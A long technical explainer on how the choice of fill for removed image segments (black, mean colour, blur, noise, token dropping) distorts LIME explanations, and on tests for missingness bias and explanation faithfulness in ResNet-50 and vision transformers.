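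A random colour avoids favouring one colour across a whole study, so it makes sense when someone explains thousands of photos and averages the results. It is a poor choice for a single explanation, because the dog in the example scores anything from −0.5 to 4.5 depending on the colour drawn, and the user sees only one of these values. One could instead draw a new colour for each masked copy, so that the regression averages over many colours. With a linear classifier and uniformly drawn brightness, this gives the same values as the mid-grey row, plus some sampling noise.

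Neither fill seems to solve the problem in convolutional networks, since Jain and colleagues report that both disturbed a ResNet-50's predictions in much the same way as black fill did.

### Fills made from the photo itself

By default, the public lime library fills each removed segment with its own mean colour. This looks less artificial than blacking segments out and largely preserves the edges between them. Using this fill assumes that a segment's information is in its detail, not its average colour.

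In the example, this fill gives zero for all three segments, because a uniform segment is identical to its own mean. Real segments vary inside, so their scores are rarely exactly zero, but they can still be badly misleading. If a segment has two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the classifier has a weight of 3 for both, the segment contributes 3.0 to the classifier's score. Its mean is 0.5, so its LIME score is 3 · (−0.3) + 3 · 0.3 = 0. With weights of −1 and 3, it would contribute 2.2 and get a LIME score of 1.2. With this fill, the LIME score measures how well the weights align with the variation inside the segment and omits any response to its overall colour.

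Quickshift, the library's default segmentation algorithm, groups pixels of similar colour. The better it does this, the less the image changes when a segment is filled with its mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that a segment may score near zero when the fill resembles it, even if the segment is important for the prediction. A square from a regular grid often includes parts of several objects, so filling it with its mean colour usually changes the image more.

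Blur works similarly. The software makes a blurred copy of the whole photo and uses it to fill in the removed segments. This produces no flat patches and few hard edges. It also matches an intuitive idea of missing information, since a person who can't make out a region sees a smear rather than a black square.

Blurring a segment doesn't remove all the information in it. Jain and colleagues used a blur that replaces each pixel with a weighted average over a window of 21 by 21 pixels, about a tenth of the photo's width. Anything much larger than the window keeps its rough shape and colour. Even when they blurred an entire photo, they could still roughly tell what its label was. Blur disturbed a ResNet-50 less than plain colours did, but some of this advantage may come only from information that the blur failed to remove.

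The definition of removal in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the idea of a leak precise. A feature is removed only if its value no longer affects the result, so any two photos that agree in all visible segments must receive the same score. Blur fails this test because it does not remove large, smooth things such as mountains, the paper's own example, and the paper treats it as an approximate way to remove information. Filling a segment with its own mean color also fails, because a black dog leaves a darker patch than a white dog does.

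Blur also shifts importance towards fine detail, as Sturmfels and colleagues note. Blurring a row of sky pixels that all have value 0.9 changes nothing, so a linear classifier's LIME score for the sky is zero. If one of the pixels belongs to a dark wire with value 0.1, averaging it with four sky pixels raises it by 0.64, to 0.74. The wire can therefore get a high score while the sky gets zero, even if the classifier weights every pixel equally.

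Any plain-colour fill leaves segments of that same colour unchanged, so one might instead choose the fill that differs most from the photo. Sturmfels and colleagues consider such a fill, which replaces each pixel with black or white, whichever is further from its original colour. In the example, the dog turns white and the grass and sky turn black, for scores of 4.5, 1.2 and 0.9. This fill changes every segment, but the dog is still visible as a white shape on a black background, so Sturmfels and colleagues reject it as a representation of absence.

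### Noise and pieces of other photos

Random noise gives each pixel its own random value. This assumes that nothing is known about a missing pixel, not even that it resembles its neighbours. An object is unlikely to match the noise over a whole segment, so noise avoids the problem with a black fill, which leaves black objects unchanged. Single pixels can match by chance, so for methods that score individual pixels, Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging over several draws.

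A linear classifier with even weights can barely distinguish noise from mid-grey, because the average of 256 random values is almost always within a few hundredths of 0.5. The two fills therefore seem equivalent under the linear formula, but a convolutional network can easily distinguish them and may treat them very differently. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in natural photos, but in noise they differ by a third of the full brightness range on average, so filters that respond to edges respond all over the segment.

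Some methods add noise to the original pixels instead of replacing them. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, the fill exceeds the photo by 0.5 on average, and the formula gives each segment −0.5 times its weight. The dog scores 2.5, the grass −1 and the sky −0.5, and they would score the same in any other photo because the photo's brightness cancels out of the formula. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) find a similar change when they use fills to grade explanation methods on a linear classifier. With a black fill, the correct order for removing pixels depends on weight times brightness, but with added noise it depends on the weight alone.

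Another option is to fill the segment with the matching region from other photos in the dataset and average the classifier's outputs over many such fills. KernelSHAP, another widely used explanation method, removes features this way by default, according to Covert and colleagues. Each inserted piece has real texture but doesn't fit its surroundings. For a linear classifier, the average equals the output from filling with the dataset mean, but for a network it usually doesn't, since a piece may contain evidence for another class, such as a cat's face or a car wheel. Averaging also takes more samples than filling with a fixed colour. Generative models instead fill the segment with content that fits the visible surroundings.

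### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

Jain and colleagues let the vision transformer split the photo into patches and add position codes as usual, and then they delete the tokens of the removed patches before the self-attention layers.

The software has to add the position codes before it deletes any tokens. If it deleted 20 tokens first and then numbered the rest, a patch from the middle of the photo would get the code of a patch further up, and the network would receive a scrambled picture. With the codes already in place, the photo has gaps where the deleted patches were.

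In the attention layers, each token receives a weighted average of information from the others. The network computes the weights by comparing tokens, and they always add up to 1. Suppose a token draws on three others with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the software deletes the third token, the remaining weights rise to 0.625 and 0.375. If it blacks out the patch instead, the black token still receives some weight and contributes whatever the network has learned to associate with black. Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens disturbed a vision transformer's predictions less than blacking out patches did.

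The software can process many masked copies at once only if they all have the same number of tokens. Jain and colleagues' code adds dummy tokens to copies that have fewer, and blocks attention to these tokens so that they don't affect the result.

Dropping a token still acts somewhat like filling the gap. In a single attention step, it gives the same average as keeping the token and replacing its content with the average of the others. This is a much milder intervention than a black square, and it uses nothing from the removed patch. But like other fills, it relies on an assumption, in this case that the missing patch would have been like the visible ones.

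Each token represents a square patch of the image, but segments often have other shapes. Jain and colleagues cautiously drop a token if any part of its patch belongs to a removed segment. Dropping only patches that lie entirely inside the removed area would leave parts of the removed object visible around its border.

Jain and colleagues describe the additional area removed as slight, but in LIME it can be large. Suppose the segments are squares of 28 by 28 pixels and the patches are 16 by 16. Many patches then overlap two or four segments, and each is kept only if LIME keeps all the segments it overlaps. If LIME keeps each segment with probability one half, a patch inside one segment is kept half the time, a patch across two segments a quarter of the time, and a patch across four one time in sixteen. Over the whole photo, about 30% of the patches are kept on average, compared with the 50%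 of the area that the masks are supposed to keep. Shared patches also create interactions between segments, because their content is visible only when several segments are present together, and a linear surrogate has to divide the effect among those segments. Jain and colleagues avoid both problems in their main experiments by using segments that coincide with the patches.

### Whether a neutral fill exists

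Sturmfels and colleagues end their comparison without naming a best fill. In their view, each fill contains an assumption about what it means for information to be missing. One can take this further and say that each fill is used to answer a different question. A black fill tests how the score would change if the region were black, and a mean fill tests how it would change if the region had an average colour. On this view, all of the answers are correct, so a fill can be useful or useless for a particular purpose but not wrong.

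Covert and colleagues define removal in a way that rules out blur. They argue that the classifier's scores should be averaged over everything the removed region could plausibly contain, given what is still visible, with likelier contents counting for more. In their view, no other approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. By that standard, fills can be judged by how closely their results approximate this average.

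Filling a black object with black is a good test of both positions. If the dog in the example has a brightness of 0, the photo scores 2.1. Blacking out the dog changes nothing, so its LIME score is 0, even though painting it white would lower the photo's score by 5.

For someone who holds that each fill tests something different, 0 is the correct answer, because filling a black region with black changes nothing. Sturmfels and colleagues mention that the inventors of integrated gradients accepted this consequence, since a method should not highlight features that it treats as missing. But the answer is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the dog. The same problem appears in Sturmfels and colleagues' blood-sugar example, where a baseline of 0 gives no importance to a patient's level of 0, even though that level is why the patient is in danger.

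The definition of removal requires only that the removed content has no influence. Filling a segment with black meets this requirement, because two photos that differ only in whether the dog is black or white become identical once the dog's region is black. Other plain colours meet it too, but each gives the remaining photo a different score, and the definition doesn't determine which score is correct.

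Averaging the score over plausible contents works better. Suppose that, in photos with this grass and this sky, half of the dogs are black and half have a brightness of 0.8. Their mean brightness is 0.4, so the average score is −5 · 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.1. Removing the black dog then lowers the score from 2.1 to 0.1, and the dog gets credit for the difference. Token dropping also avoids the problem, because it removes the dog's dark patches from the network's input, so the prediction can change.

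Averaging has two drawbacks. Nobody knows the true distribution of photos, and Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is difficult. Averaging can also give a positive score to a segment the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier looks only at the dog and ignores its leash. When the dog is hidden and the leash is visible, the gap is likely to contain a dog, so the average score is high. When the leash is hidden too, the average is lower, so the leash gets a positive score. That score reflects how dogs and leashes occur together in the data, which is a serious drawback for debugging a classifier. Filling the segment with a plain colour avoids this problem as long as the classifier really does ignore the leash.

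Picard and colleagues assessed how neutral a fill is to the classifier. They measured how much information it removes, using the fall in the network's logits, and how far it pushes images away from the training data. None of the existing fills they tested did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data. For most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image consisted only of fill.

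They then computed a fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the last layer to zero. These images differed greatly between networks, so a fill that is empty for one network does not carry over to another. In their tests, the new fill offered a better compromise than the standard ones.

Choosing a fill image that counts as empty for the network doesn't determine the LIME scores, because more than one image can qualify. In the linear example, a black image scores 0, and so does an image with a brightness of 0.6 in the dog's place and white everywhere else, since −5 · 0.6 + 2 + 1 = 0. Both are equally empty by the classifier's output. The original dog gets −0.5 and the grass 1.2 when the fill is the black image, but the dog gets 2.5 and the grass −0.8 when it is the other one. Picard and colleagues' condition is stricter because it applies to a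 whole layer and not to a single score. But a photo has far more pixel values than that layer has activations, so many images may well satisfy it.

No fill seems to be neutral for every classifier and every photo. Some fills are worse than others for a given photo, though, and a user can often see this by looking at a few masked copies before trusting any scores. If the removed object is still recognisable, the fill has left information about it in the image. If the copy looks the same with the segment "removed", a score near zero does not show whether that segment matters, and the user should repeat the run with a fill of a clearly different colour.

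## Testing whether a classifier ignores removed regions

A grey square that a person hardly notices may strongly affect a classifier's output, so looking at a few masked copies of a photo is not enough to judge a fill's effect on the classifier. That effect is worth testing separately before generating any explanations.

Researchers test for missingness bias, the classifier's reaction to the replacement pixels themselves. A network such as ResNet-50 can't score a photo with a real gap in it, so they look for signs of the bias across many photos.

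### Removing regions in three orders

The test needs a few thousand ordinary photos and the fill that LIME will use. The tester divides each photo into segments, replaces more and more of them with the fill, and records the predicted class at every stage.

This test is worth running with three orders of removal. A random order produces images like LIME's own masked copies. Removing the most salient segments first, meaning those that seem to affect the prediction most, takes the object away early, so the prediction should change. Removing the least salient segments first takes away mostly background, so a classifier that ignores removed regions should keep its prediction for a long time. If the prediction changes early anyway, the cause is probably the fill rather than the lost background.

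Jain and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 to compute a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the output, and ranked the segments with it. They used the same order for every network and treated it as a rough guide to relevance. This choice arguably favours ResNet-50, because the segments removed first are the ones that appear to influence its output least.

Choosing the random order of patch removal in advance also helps. *Growing to See* (2026), which tests newly trained vision transformers with ImageNet's mean colour as the fill, uses one random order per photo at every stage and for every model with the same patch grid. The 50% mask then contains all of the 25% mask, and no model gets an easier set of masks than another.

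At each stage, one can measure how widely the predictions spread over the classes. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

*p* is the share of photos that the classifier assigns to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. The entropy is ln 1000, or about 6.9, if the classifier uses 1000 classes equally often, and 2.3 if it uses only ten equally often. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of photos in every class, so a good classifier's entropy should stay near 6.9. A steep fall means that masking makes the classifier assign very different photos to the same few classes.

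Entropy doesn't show whether the prediction for an individual photo has changed, so one also counts how many predictions have changed. Some of these changes are legitimate, since "dog" is no longer a sensible answer once the dog has been removed. It therefore helps to check how closely the new class is related to the old one, using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. In this hierarchy, a flatworm is close to a sea slug and far from a crossword puzzle.

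### The results for ResNet-50

Jain and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 photos, every fifth photo in ImageNet's validation set, and removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million. Both networks were trained on photos altered only by random cropping and mirroring, so neither was trained to handle artificially blanked regions.

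As more patches were removed, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photos. With half of the patches removed at random, the classes it predicted most often included "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and the entropy of its predictions fell steeply. ViT-S's predictions remained spread almost evenly across classes. For one photo of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". The "crossword puzzle" prediction describes the mask, since scattered black squares make a photo look a bit like a crossword.

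ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly in all three orders, including the one that removes the least salient patches first. By the time 25% of the image was gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original predictions much longer, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The comparison of how related the new and old classes are is slightly uneven, because each network's average covers only the photos on which its prediction changed. For ViT-S, these may include many photos that were already nearly tied between two similar classes, which would raise its average.

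The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches blacked out. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping tokens improved its results further. So a good part of the advantage comes from the network.

ResNet-50's predictions also drifted when the other fills replaced black, though less with blur. Three other convolutional networks, InceptionV3, VGG-16 and the smaller ResNet-18, had the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, ResNet-50 again changed its predictions faster than ViT-S.

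Jain and colleagues also varied the segments. ResNet-50 reacted to the removal of SLIC superpixels and of squares 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels wide, but less when the squares were very large. One likely reason is that large squares create fewer artificial edges. If half of a photo is removed at random in 16-pixel squares, the borders between kept and removed squares total about 2,900 pixels. With 56-pixel squares, they total only about 670. Large squares also leave bigger pieces of the object intact, so edges may not be the whole explanation.

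### Other networks and later tests

These were standard networks in 2022, and some were already old, so it matters whether others have found the same thing. In an independent test of ResNet-50, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, averaged the network's accuracy over all stages of removal, from the complete photo to a fully masked one. They divided each photo into about 200 segments. With a black fill, the averages were as follows:

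| Segments | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of 16 by 16 pixels | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

In the row for squares, removing random squares surprisingly did more damage than removing the most salient squares first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the random squares forming a pattern like a maze or crossword, while the most salient squares form a contiguous blob. With superpixels, removing the most salient segments first did the most damage, as expected. Part of that difference is an artefact, because they ranked each segment by its total saliency, which puts large superpixels first and removes more of the photo at each step. The random column doesn't have this problem, and it still suggests that a grid of squares is an especially bad choice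 for ResNet-50.

A WordNet similarity value means little unless it is compared with the value for randomly paired classes. In their tables, predictions with random black squares had an average similarity of 0.57 to the true labels, though only 18% were correct. If the correct predictions count as 1, the wrong ones must average about 0.48, even though many were poor guesses such as "maze" and "crossword".

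A classifier can pass the test with one fill and fail it with another. EfficientNet, a more recent convolutional network, had an average accuracy of 0.66 when the random squares were grey and 0.25 when they were black. It was trained on images with grey patches. Passing the test with grey squares is therefore no reason to trust a LIME explanation that fills removed regions with black.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), Malik, Shamshad and colleagues tested a wider range of networks on 5,000 ImageNet photos with random squares set to zero. ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network, and Swin-T is a transformer that starts from patches only 4 pixels wide. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

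| Squares set to zero | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 97.2 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| 20%, 16 pixels wide | 39.9 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| 50%, 16 pixels wide | 2.4 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 91.1 |
| 50%, 8 pixels wide | 0.6 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 85.4 |

(The percentages in the left column involve an inference. The original caption gives a range of 10% to 90%, but there are ten rows, and the first is practically identical for both sizes of square, so it must be for complete photos.)

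ResNet-50's performance collapses here too, but the result for ConvNeXt-T shows that some convolutional networks are less vulnerable. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) similarly reports that RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large filters, withstood the removal of foreground patches better than a vision transformer did. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from architecture, because many modern training recipes cover parts of the training photos. Jain and colleagues avoided that problem by training both of their networks with the same simple image variations.

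In the last row, ViT-S fell from 85% to 26% when the squares shrank from 16 pixels to 8, although the same share of the photo was missing. Each of its tokens covers four of the small squares. If half of these squares are blacked out at random, a token has a one in sixteen chance of staying intact, so about 12 of the 196 tokens do, compared with 98 for 16-pixel squares. The transformers' good results with blacked-out regions therefore depend on segments that line up with the tokens.

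*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that large models combining vision and language also perform fairly well when image patches are blacked out. But the advantage of transformers over convolutional networks is less clear when real objects block the view. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (2024) reports mixed results and finds that a model's accuracy on unobstructed photos predicts its ranking on obstructed ones fairly well. This suggests that ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy comes more from artificial blanks than from seeing only part of an object.

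Researchers still use random masking to test new networks. *CODI* (2026), for example, compares vision transformers by masking random patches, masking patches that receive much attention, and shuffling patches. These comparisons show which network stays most accurate. A LIME user only needs to know whether a particular network reacts to a particular fill at the masking level LIME uses.

### Where LIME's masks fall

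When LIME removes each patch with probability ½, the number removed from a grid of 196 patches has a mean of 196 · ½ = 98 and a standard deviation of √(196 · ½ · ½) = 7. A quarter of the photo is 49 patches, seven standard deviations below the mean, and fewer than one mask in a trillion removes so few. In a run with 1,000 masks, practically every query therefore removes more than a quarter of the photo, and by that point ResNet-50's predictions had become largely unrelated to the photo.

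Using fewer segments changes little. With 60 superpixels, a mask removes 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9, and roughly one mask in 15,000 removes a quarter of the segments or fewer.

Removing one patch at a time keeps the input closer to the original photo. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop a single token, record how far the class probability falls, and put the token back before moving on to the next. Every query keeps 195 of the 196 tokens. However, this method misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the classifier, removing one eye changes nothing, so both eyes get a score of zero.

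A masked copy can still be useful to LIME when the classifier gets it wrong, because LIME records the score of one chosen class, whereas the test records only which class scores highest. For example, if half of a photo is black, the logit for "maze" might be 15, while the logit for "flatworm" is 10 with the worm visible and 7 with it hidden. "Maze" scores highest both times, but hiding the worm still lowers the "flatworm" logit by 3. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "flatworm" falls only from 0.0067 to 0.0003. Explaining the logit, as Jain and colleagues do, therefore preserves information that explaining the probability may lose. Anyone using the test to assess masking for LIME should also record the logit of the class they want to explain.

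### When the ranking survives

A classifier can even react strongly to the fill without changing the order of the LIME scores. Suppose that every removed segment lowers the score by the same amount *c*, whichever segment it is. Let s(z′) be the score without this effect and *d* the number of segments. The classifier then returns

s(z′) − c · (number removed) = s(z′) − c·d + c · (z′₁ + z′₂ + … )

The extra part is a constant plus *c* times each mask entry, which a linear surrogate can reproduce exactly. Its intercept falls by c·d, and every LIME score rises by *c*. (The ridge penalty shrinks this slightly.)

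With 196 segments and c = 0.05, an average mask removes 98 segments and lowers the class's logit by 98 · 0.05 = 4.9, enough to change many predictions. The classifier would fail the prediction test, but LIME would still rank the segments correctly because every score rises by the same 0.05. For example, true scores of 0.30 for a snout, 0.10 for a paw and −0.02 for the owner become 0.35, 0.15 and 0.03. The owner's score changes sign, however, so the owner now appears to support "dog". If nearly all segments of a photo have positive scores, a shift of this kind is one possible reason.

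The order of the segments can change when the effect of the black patch itself differs between them. For example, if the patch alone lowers the classifier's output by 0.10 near the centre and by 0.02 near the border, a central segment with a true score of 0.05 gets 0.15 and a border segment with a true score of 0.10 gets 0.12, so the less important segment ranks first.

Colour can have the same effect. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that blacking out a prairie grouse often led ResNet-50 to predict "black grouse", and that a blacked-out bee-eater, a colourful bird, was classified as a kite or a vulture. Removing a segment then lowers the score for the correct class partly by adding evidence for another bird. The outline of the removed region can have the opposite effect. A black patch shaped exactly like a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the score may barely fall, and LIME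 would underestimate the object's importance. This risk is greatest with segments that follow whole objects, which are otherwise useful because they avoid splitting an object's score.

A network's reaction to the pattern of blanks can also disturb the ranking by adding noise. For example, a network's output might fall by a fixed amount *e* for every border between a kept patch and a removed one. Each neighbour of a given patch differs from it half of the time, whether that patch is kept or removed. The average drop is therefore the same in both cases, and with equal weights and enough masks, the borders contribute nothing to any LIME score. But the number of borders varies from mask to mask, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 on a 14-by-14 grid. With 1,000 masks, this variation leaves a random error of about 0.7·*e* in each LIME score, which is enough to change the ranking if the true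 scores are small. More masks would reduce this error, but they would not reduce the effect of a drop that depends on position or colour.

All of this assumes that the reaction adds to a score that still responds to the photo. If the blanks overwhelm the network so much that the snout no longer affects the logit, the true differences disappear from the data and LIME can rank only noise. The prediction test can't distinguish this from a harmless constant drop in the logit. A user can partly check for it by hiding and showing the main object in copies that already have half of their other segments removed, and seeing whether the logit changes.

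### Reducing the bias to one number

To compare fills or classifiers, it is convenient to have a single figure. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

missingness bias = Σ m · ln(m / q)

The sum runs over the classes. For each class, *q* is its share of the predictions on complete images and *m* is its share on masked images. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero if all shares stay the same.

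Suppose a classifier divides its predictions equally between "tumor" and "healthy" on complete scans. On masked scans, it predicts "tumor" for 20% and "healthy" for 80%. The divergence is

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 ≈ 0.19 nats

Swapping the two sets changes the divergence to 0.22, so published values are comparable only if they use the same order. The divergence becomes infinite if the classifier predicts a class on the masked images that it never predicted on the complete ones, which can easily happen with many classes and few photos.

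This measure is closely related to the entropy in Jain and colleagues' test. When the predictions on complete images are spread evenly, the divergence equals the entropy lost through masking. In the example, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50, a loss equal to the divergence of 0.19.

The main weakness of the divergence between class shares before and after masking is that label changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a classifier labels 100 scans "tumor" and 100 "healthy", and masking changes 40 labels in each direction, the shares stay equal and the divergence is zero, although 40% of the predictions have changed. The divergence should therefore always appear next to the share of changed predictions.

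But a positive value doesn't prove that the classifier has missingness bias. If each tumor fits inside one patch and half of all patches are removed at random, half of the tumors disappear too. A perfect classifier that answers "healthy" whenever no tumor is visible could then go from giving that answer for 50% of images to giving it for 75%, a divergence of 0.13 nats without any missingness bias. This problem arises whenever a class is defined by the absence of something. It is less serious for ImageNet, which has no class for an empty photo.

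This objection doesn't apply to the brain scan whose classification changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when Sridhar and colleagues blacked out irrelevant areas. The tumor was still visible, so lost evidence can't explain the change. The same model still answered "tumor" when they blacked out much of the scan but left part of the relevant area visible. Their result over many scans shows that the effect was not limited to this one, but it is less conclusive because sparing the central patches reduces the number of hidden tumors without ruling them out.

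Even this doesn't settle whether LIME would rank the patches of the scan wrongly. If every blacked-out patch pushed the model towards "healthy" by the same amount, the patches with the tumor would still rank highest. But the push may have been uneven. In selected examples, border patches received less importance after Sridhar and colleagues corrected the model's outputs for the bias.

They measured the divergence at sixteen levels of masking, from none to fifteen sixteenths of the patches, and report that its severity depends strongly on the level. For LIME, the relevant level is one half. In scans, many patches are already black, so masking half the patches with black may alter much less than half of the picture.

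A model with a built-in way to handle missing inputs should still be tested. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, accepts tables with missing entries without filling them in. On two collections of medical records, Sridhar and colleagues found that using this feature may make the bias worse. Token dropping did well in Jain and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, but a transformer trained on other images should go through the same test before anyone relies on it.

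## Testing whether a LIME explanation can be relied on

LIME can rank segments correctly even when the classifier reacts strongly to the fill, so if the classifier fails its test, the explanations still need to be tested separately. The property to test is faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

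Nobody knows how much each segment of a photo contributes to the output of a network like ResNet-50, so researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with and use indirect tests instead. They can repeat LIME with different fills for the removed segments and check whether the same segments score highest. In the top-k ablation test, they remove the k segments with the highest LIME scores and check whether the prediction changes.

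### Repeating LIME with different fills

The first test explains the same photo several times, with the same segments but a different fill each time. The tester keeps the k highest-scoring segments from each run and compares the lists in pairs, using Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of segments on both lists) / (number of segments on at least one list)

The similarity is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Values in between look lower than one might expect. For example, two lists of 20 segments that share 13 have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48.

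Two lists drawn at random also share some segments. With 196 patches, each patch on one list of 20 has a 20/196 chance of being on the other, so the lists share about two patches. The similarity is then about 2/38, or 0.05. For lists of length k from d segments, the chance level is approximately k/(2d − k), which rises quickly with k:

| Length of each list | 10 | 20 | 50 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
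| Patches shared by chance | 0.5 | 2 | 13 | 49 |
| Chance similarity | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

A similarity of 0.33 would therefore be well above chance for the top 20 patches, but no better than chance for the top 98.

Jain and colleagues ran this test on 10,000 ImageNet photos. They used eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For a range of list lengths, they averaged the similarity over all photos and all 28 pairs of colours. ResNet-50's explanations agreed little more than random ones did, so someone who switched from a black fill to a blue one would get a largely different list of important patches.

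Sampling noise may account for part of this disagreement. Suppose the part of the logit that the surrogate doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 masks and 196 patches, each LIME score then has a standard error of about 0.14, and two patches whose true scores differ by 0.1 come out in the wrong order in about three runs out of ten. Repeating LIME with the same fill colour and new masks would show how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. If two runs with a black fill agree no better than a run with black and a run with blue, the fill is not the main problem. Jain and colleagues compared their results with random lists but don't report this control.

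The explanations can also disagree when the network handles strange inputs well. The linear classifier in the example with the dog, grass and sky has no weakness of this kind, yet it would fail the test badly. LIME ranks its segments grass, sky, dog with a black fill and dog, sky, grass with a white fill. Each ranking correctly describes the effect of its fill colour. But whatever its cause, the disagreement is a problem for a user who wants a single list of important regions.

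When LIME drops a vision transformer's tokens, the explanations agree perfectly across colours because the colour is never used. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement holds by construction. It is not evidence of faithfulness, since a program that always ranked the patches from top left to bottom right would get the same perfect similarity. A fairer comparison paints over the patches in both networks, and Jain and colleagues plot a curve for ViT-S with coloured patches, but they draw no conclusion from it in their text.

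Close agreement between the explanations from the eight painted fills would not prove them reliable either, because all eight colours are flat and create sharp edges around the removed patches. If a network reacts to those edges, the eight explanations may share the same error. Adding a blur or noise fill to the set makes a shared error less likely.

### Removing the top-ranked segments

In the top-k ablation test, the tester removes segments from the complete photo in order of their LIME scores, highest first, and records after each removal whether the classifier still predicts the original class. Repeating this over many photos gives a curve showing the share of predictions that stay the same after k segments are removed. A steeper fall is supposed to indicate a better explanation.

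A common variant, the deletion test, records the class score at each step and reports the area under the curve of these scores, so a lower value is better. The insertion test, which Bansal and colleagues used, puts the segments back instead, so a higher value is better. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses both tests to evaluate LIME on images of documents.

Jain and colleagues applied the ablation test to ResNet-50 and ViT-S, with four explanations for each network:

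- the network's own LIME explanation
- the explanation of a network with the same architecture that they had trained from a different random seed
- the explanation of the other architecture
- a random order

The second explanation makes this a demanding comparison, because two networks of the same architecture presumably recognise a dog by roughly similar features. An explanation that only highlights the dog should therefore do well on either network. If a network's own explanation still does better, LIME has probably found something specific to that network.

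On ResNet-50, all four explanations, including the random order, changed predictions at roughly the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed predictions fastest and the explanation from its sibling network came second, while the ResNet explanation and the random order changed few predictions.

The ResNet explanation helped little on ViT-S, where the test can detect differences. Jain and colleagues expected it to do poorly because it describes a different network. But both networks learned to recognise the same classes from the same photos, so one might expect their important regions to overlap at least somewhat. The poor result therefore suggests that LIME had found little of general relevance on the ResNet, though the test can't rule out that the two networks rely on different regions.

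Jain and colleagues repeated the test with superpixels. The explanations were again harder to tell apart on ResNet-50 than on ViT-S, and removing random superpixels quickly changed ResNet-50's predictions. Removing random superpixels also affected ViT-S more than removing random patches had, probably because the superpixels were larger on average.

They also tried explaining ResNet-50's predictions with another method, which Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017. It gives every patch a weight between 0 and 1 and blends the patch with black, so that a weight of 0.3 leaves 30% of the original and 70% black. An optimiser then adjusts the 196 weights to make the class score as low as possible, with penalties for hiding too much of the photo and for ragged masks. This method can't use token dropping, because the optimiser needs partial weights and a token is either present or absent. In the ablation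 test, its explanations were indistinguishable from random ones, as LIME's were. The weakness on ResNet-50 is therefore not specific to LIME's linear surrogate.

### When LIME and the test use the same fill

LIME and the ablation test both measure how the classifier's score changes when segments are removed. If both use the same fill, they share the errors it causes. For instance, if black patches lower the score more near the centre of the image than near the border, LIME with black patches overrates central segments. An ablation test with black patches would also show larger drops for central segments, so it would rate the wrong ranking above the correct one.

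For a linear classifier, the test is completely circular. If the fill is the same one LIME used, removing a segment lowers the score by exactly its LIME score, so LIME's order is by definition the best possible. The photo of the dog, the grass and the sky shows what happens if the fills differ. Its score is 1.6 when complete, and the table gives its score after LIME's top-ranked segment is removed.

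| | Test with black | Test with white |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with black (grass ranks first) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| LIME with white (dog ranks first) | 2.1 | −2.9 |

Each explanation passes when the test uses its own colour. With the other colour, the score rises when it should fall.

The fill also affects the results when researchers use such tests to compare explanation methods. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photos, and the ranking of the methods changed markedly with the fill. The ranking was also unstable for a vision transformer. Their linear example, in which a black fill and added noise require different orders of removal, shows that the problem isn't limited to deep networks. Anyone who chooses the fill can therefore favour a particular method, deliberately or by accident.

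The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable. It starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. They say it gives higher scores to methods that return the network to inputs similar to the training data in as few steps as possible.

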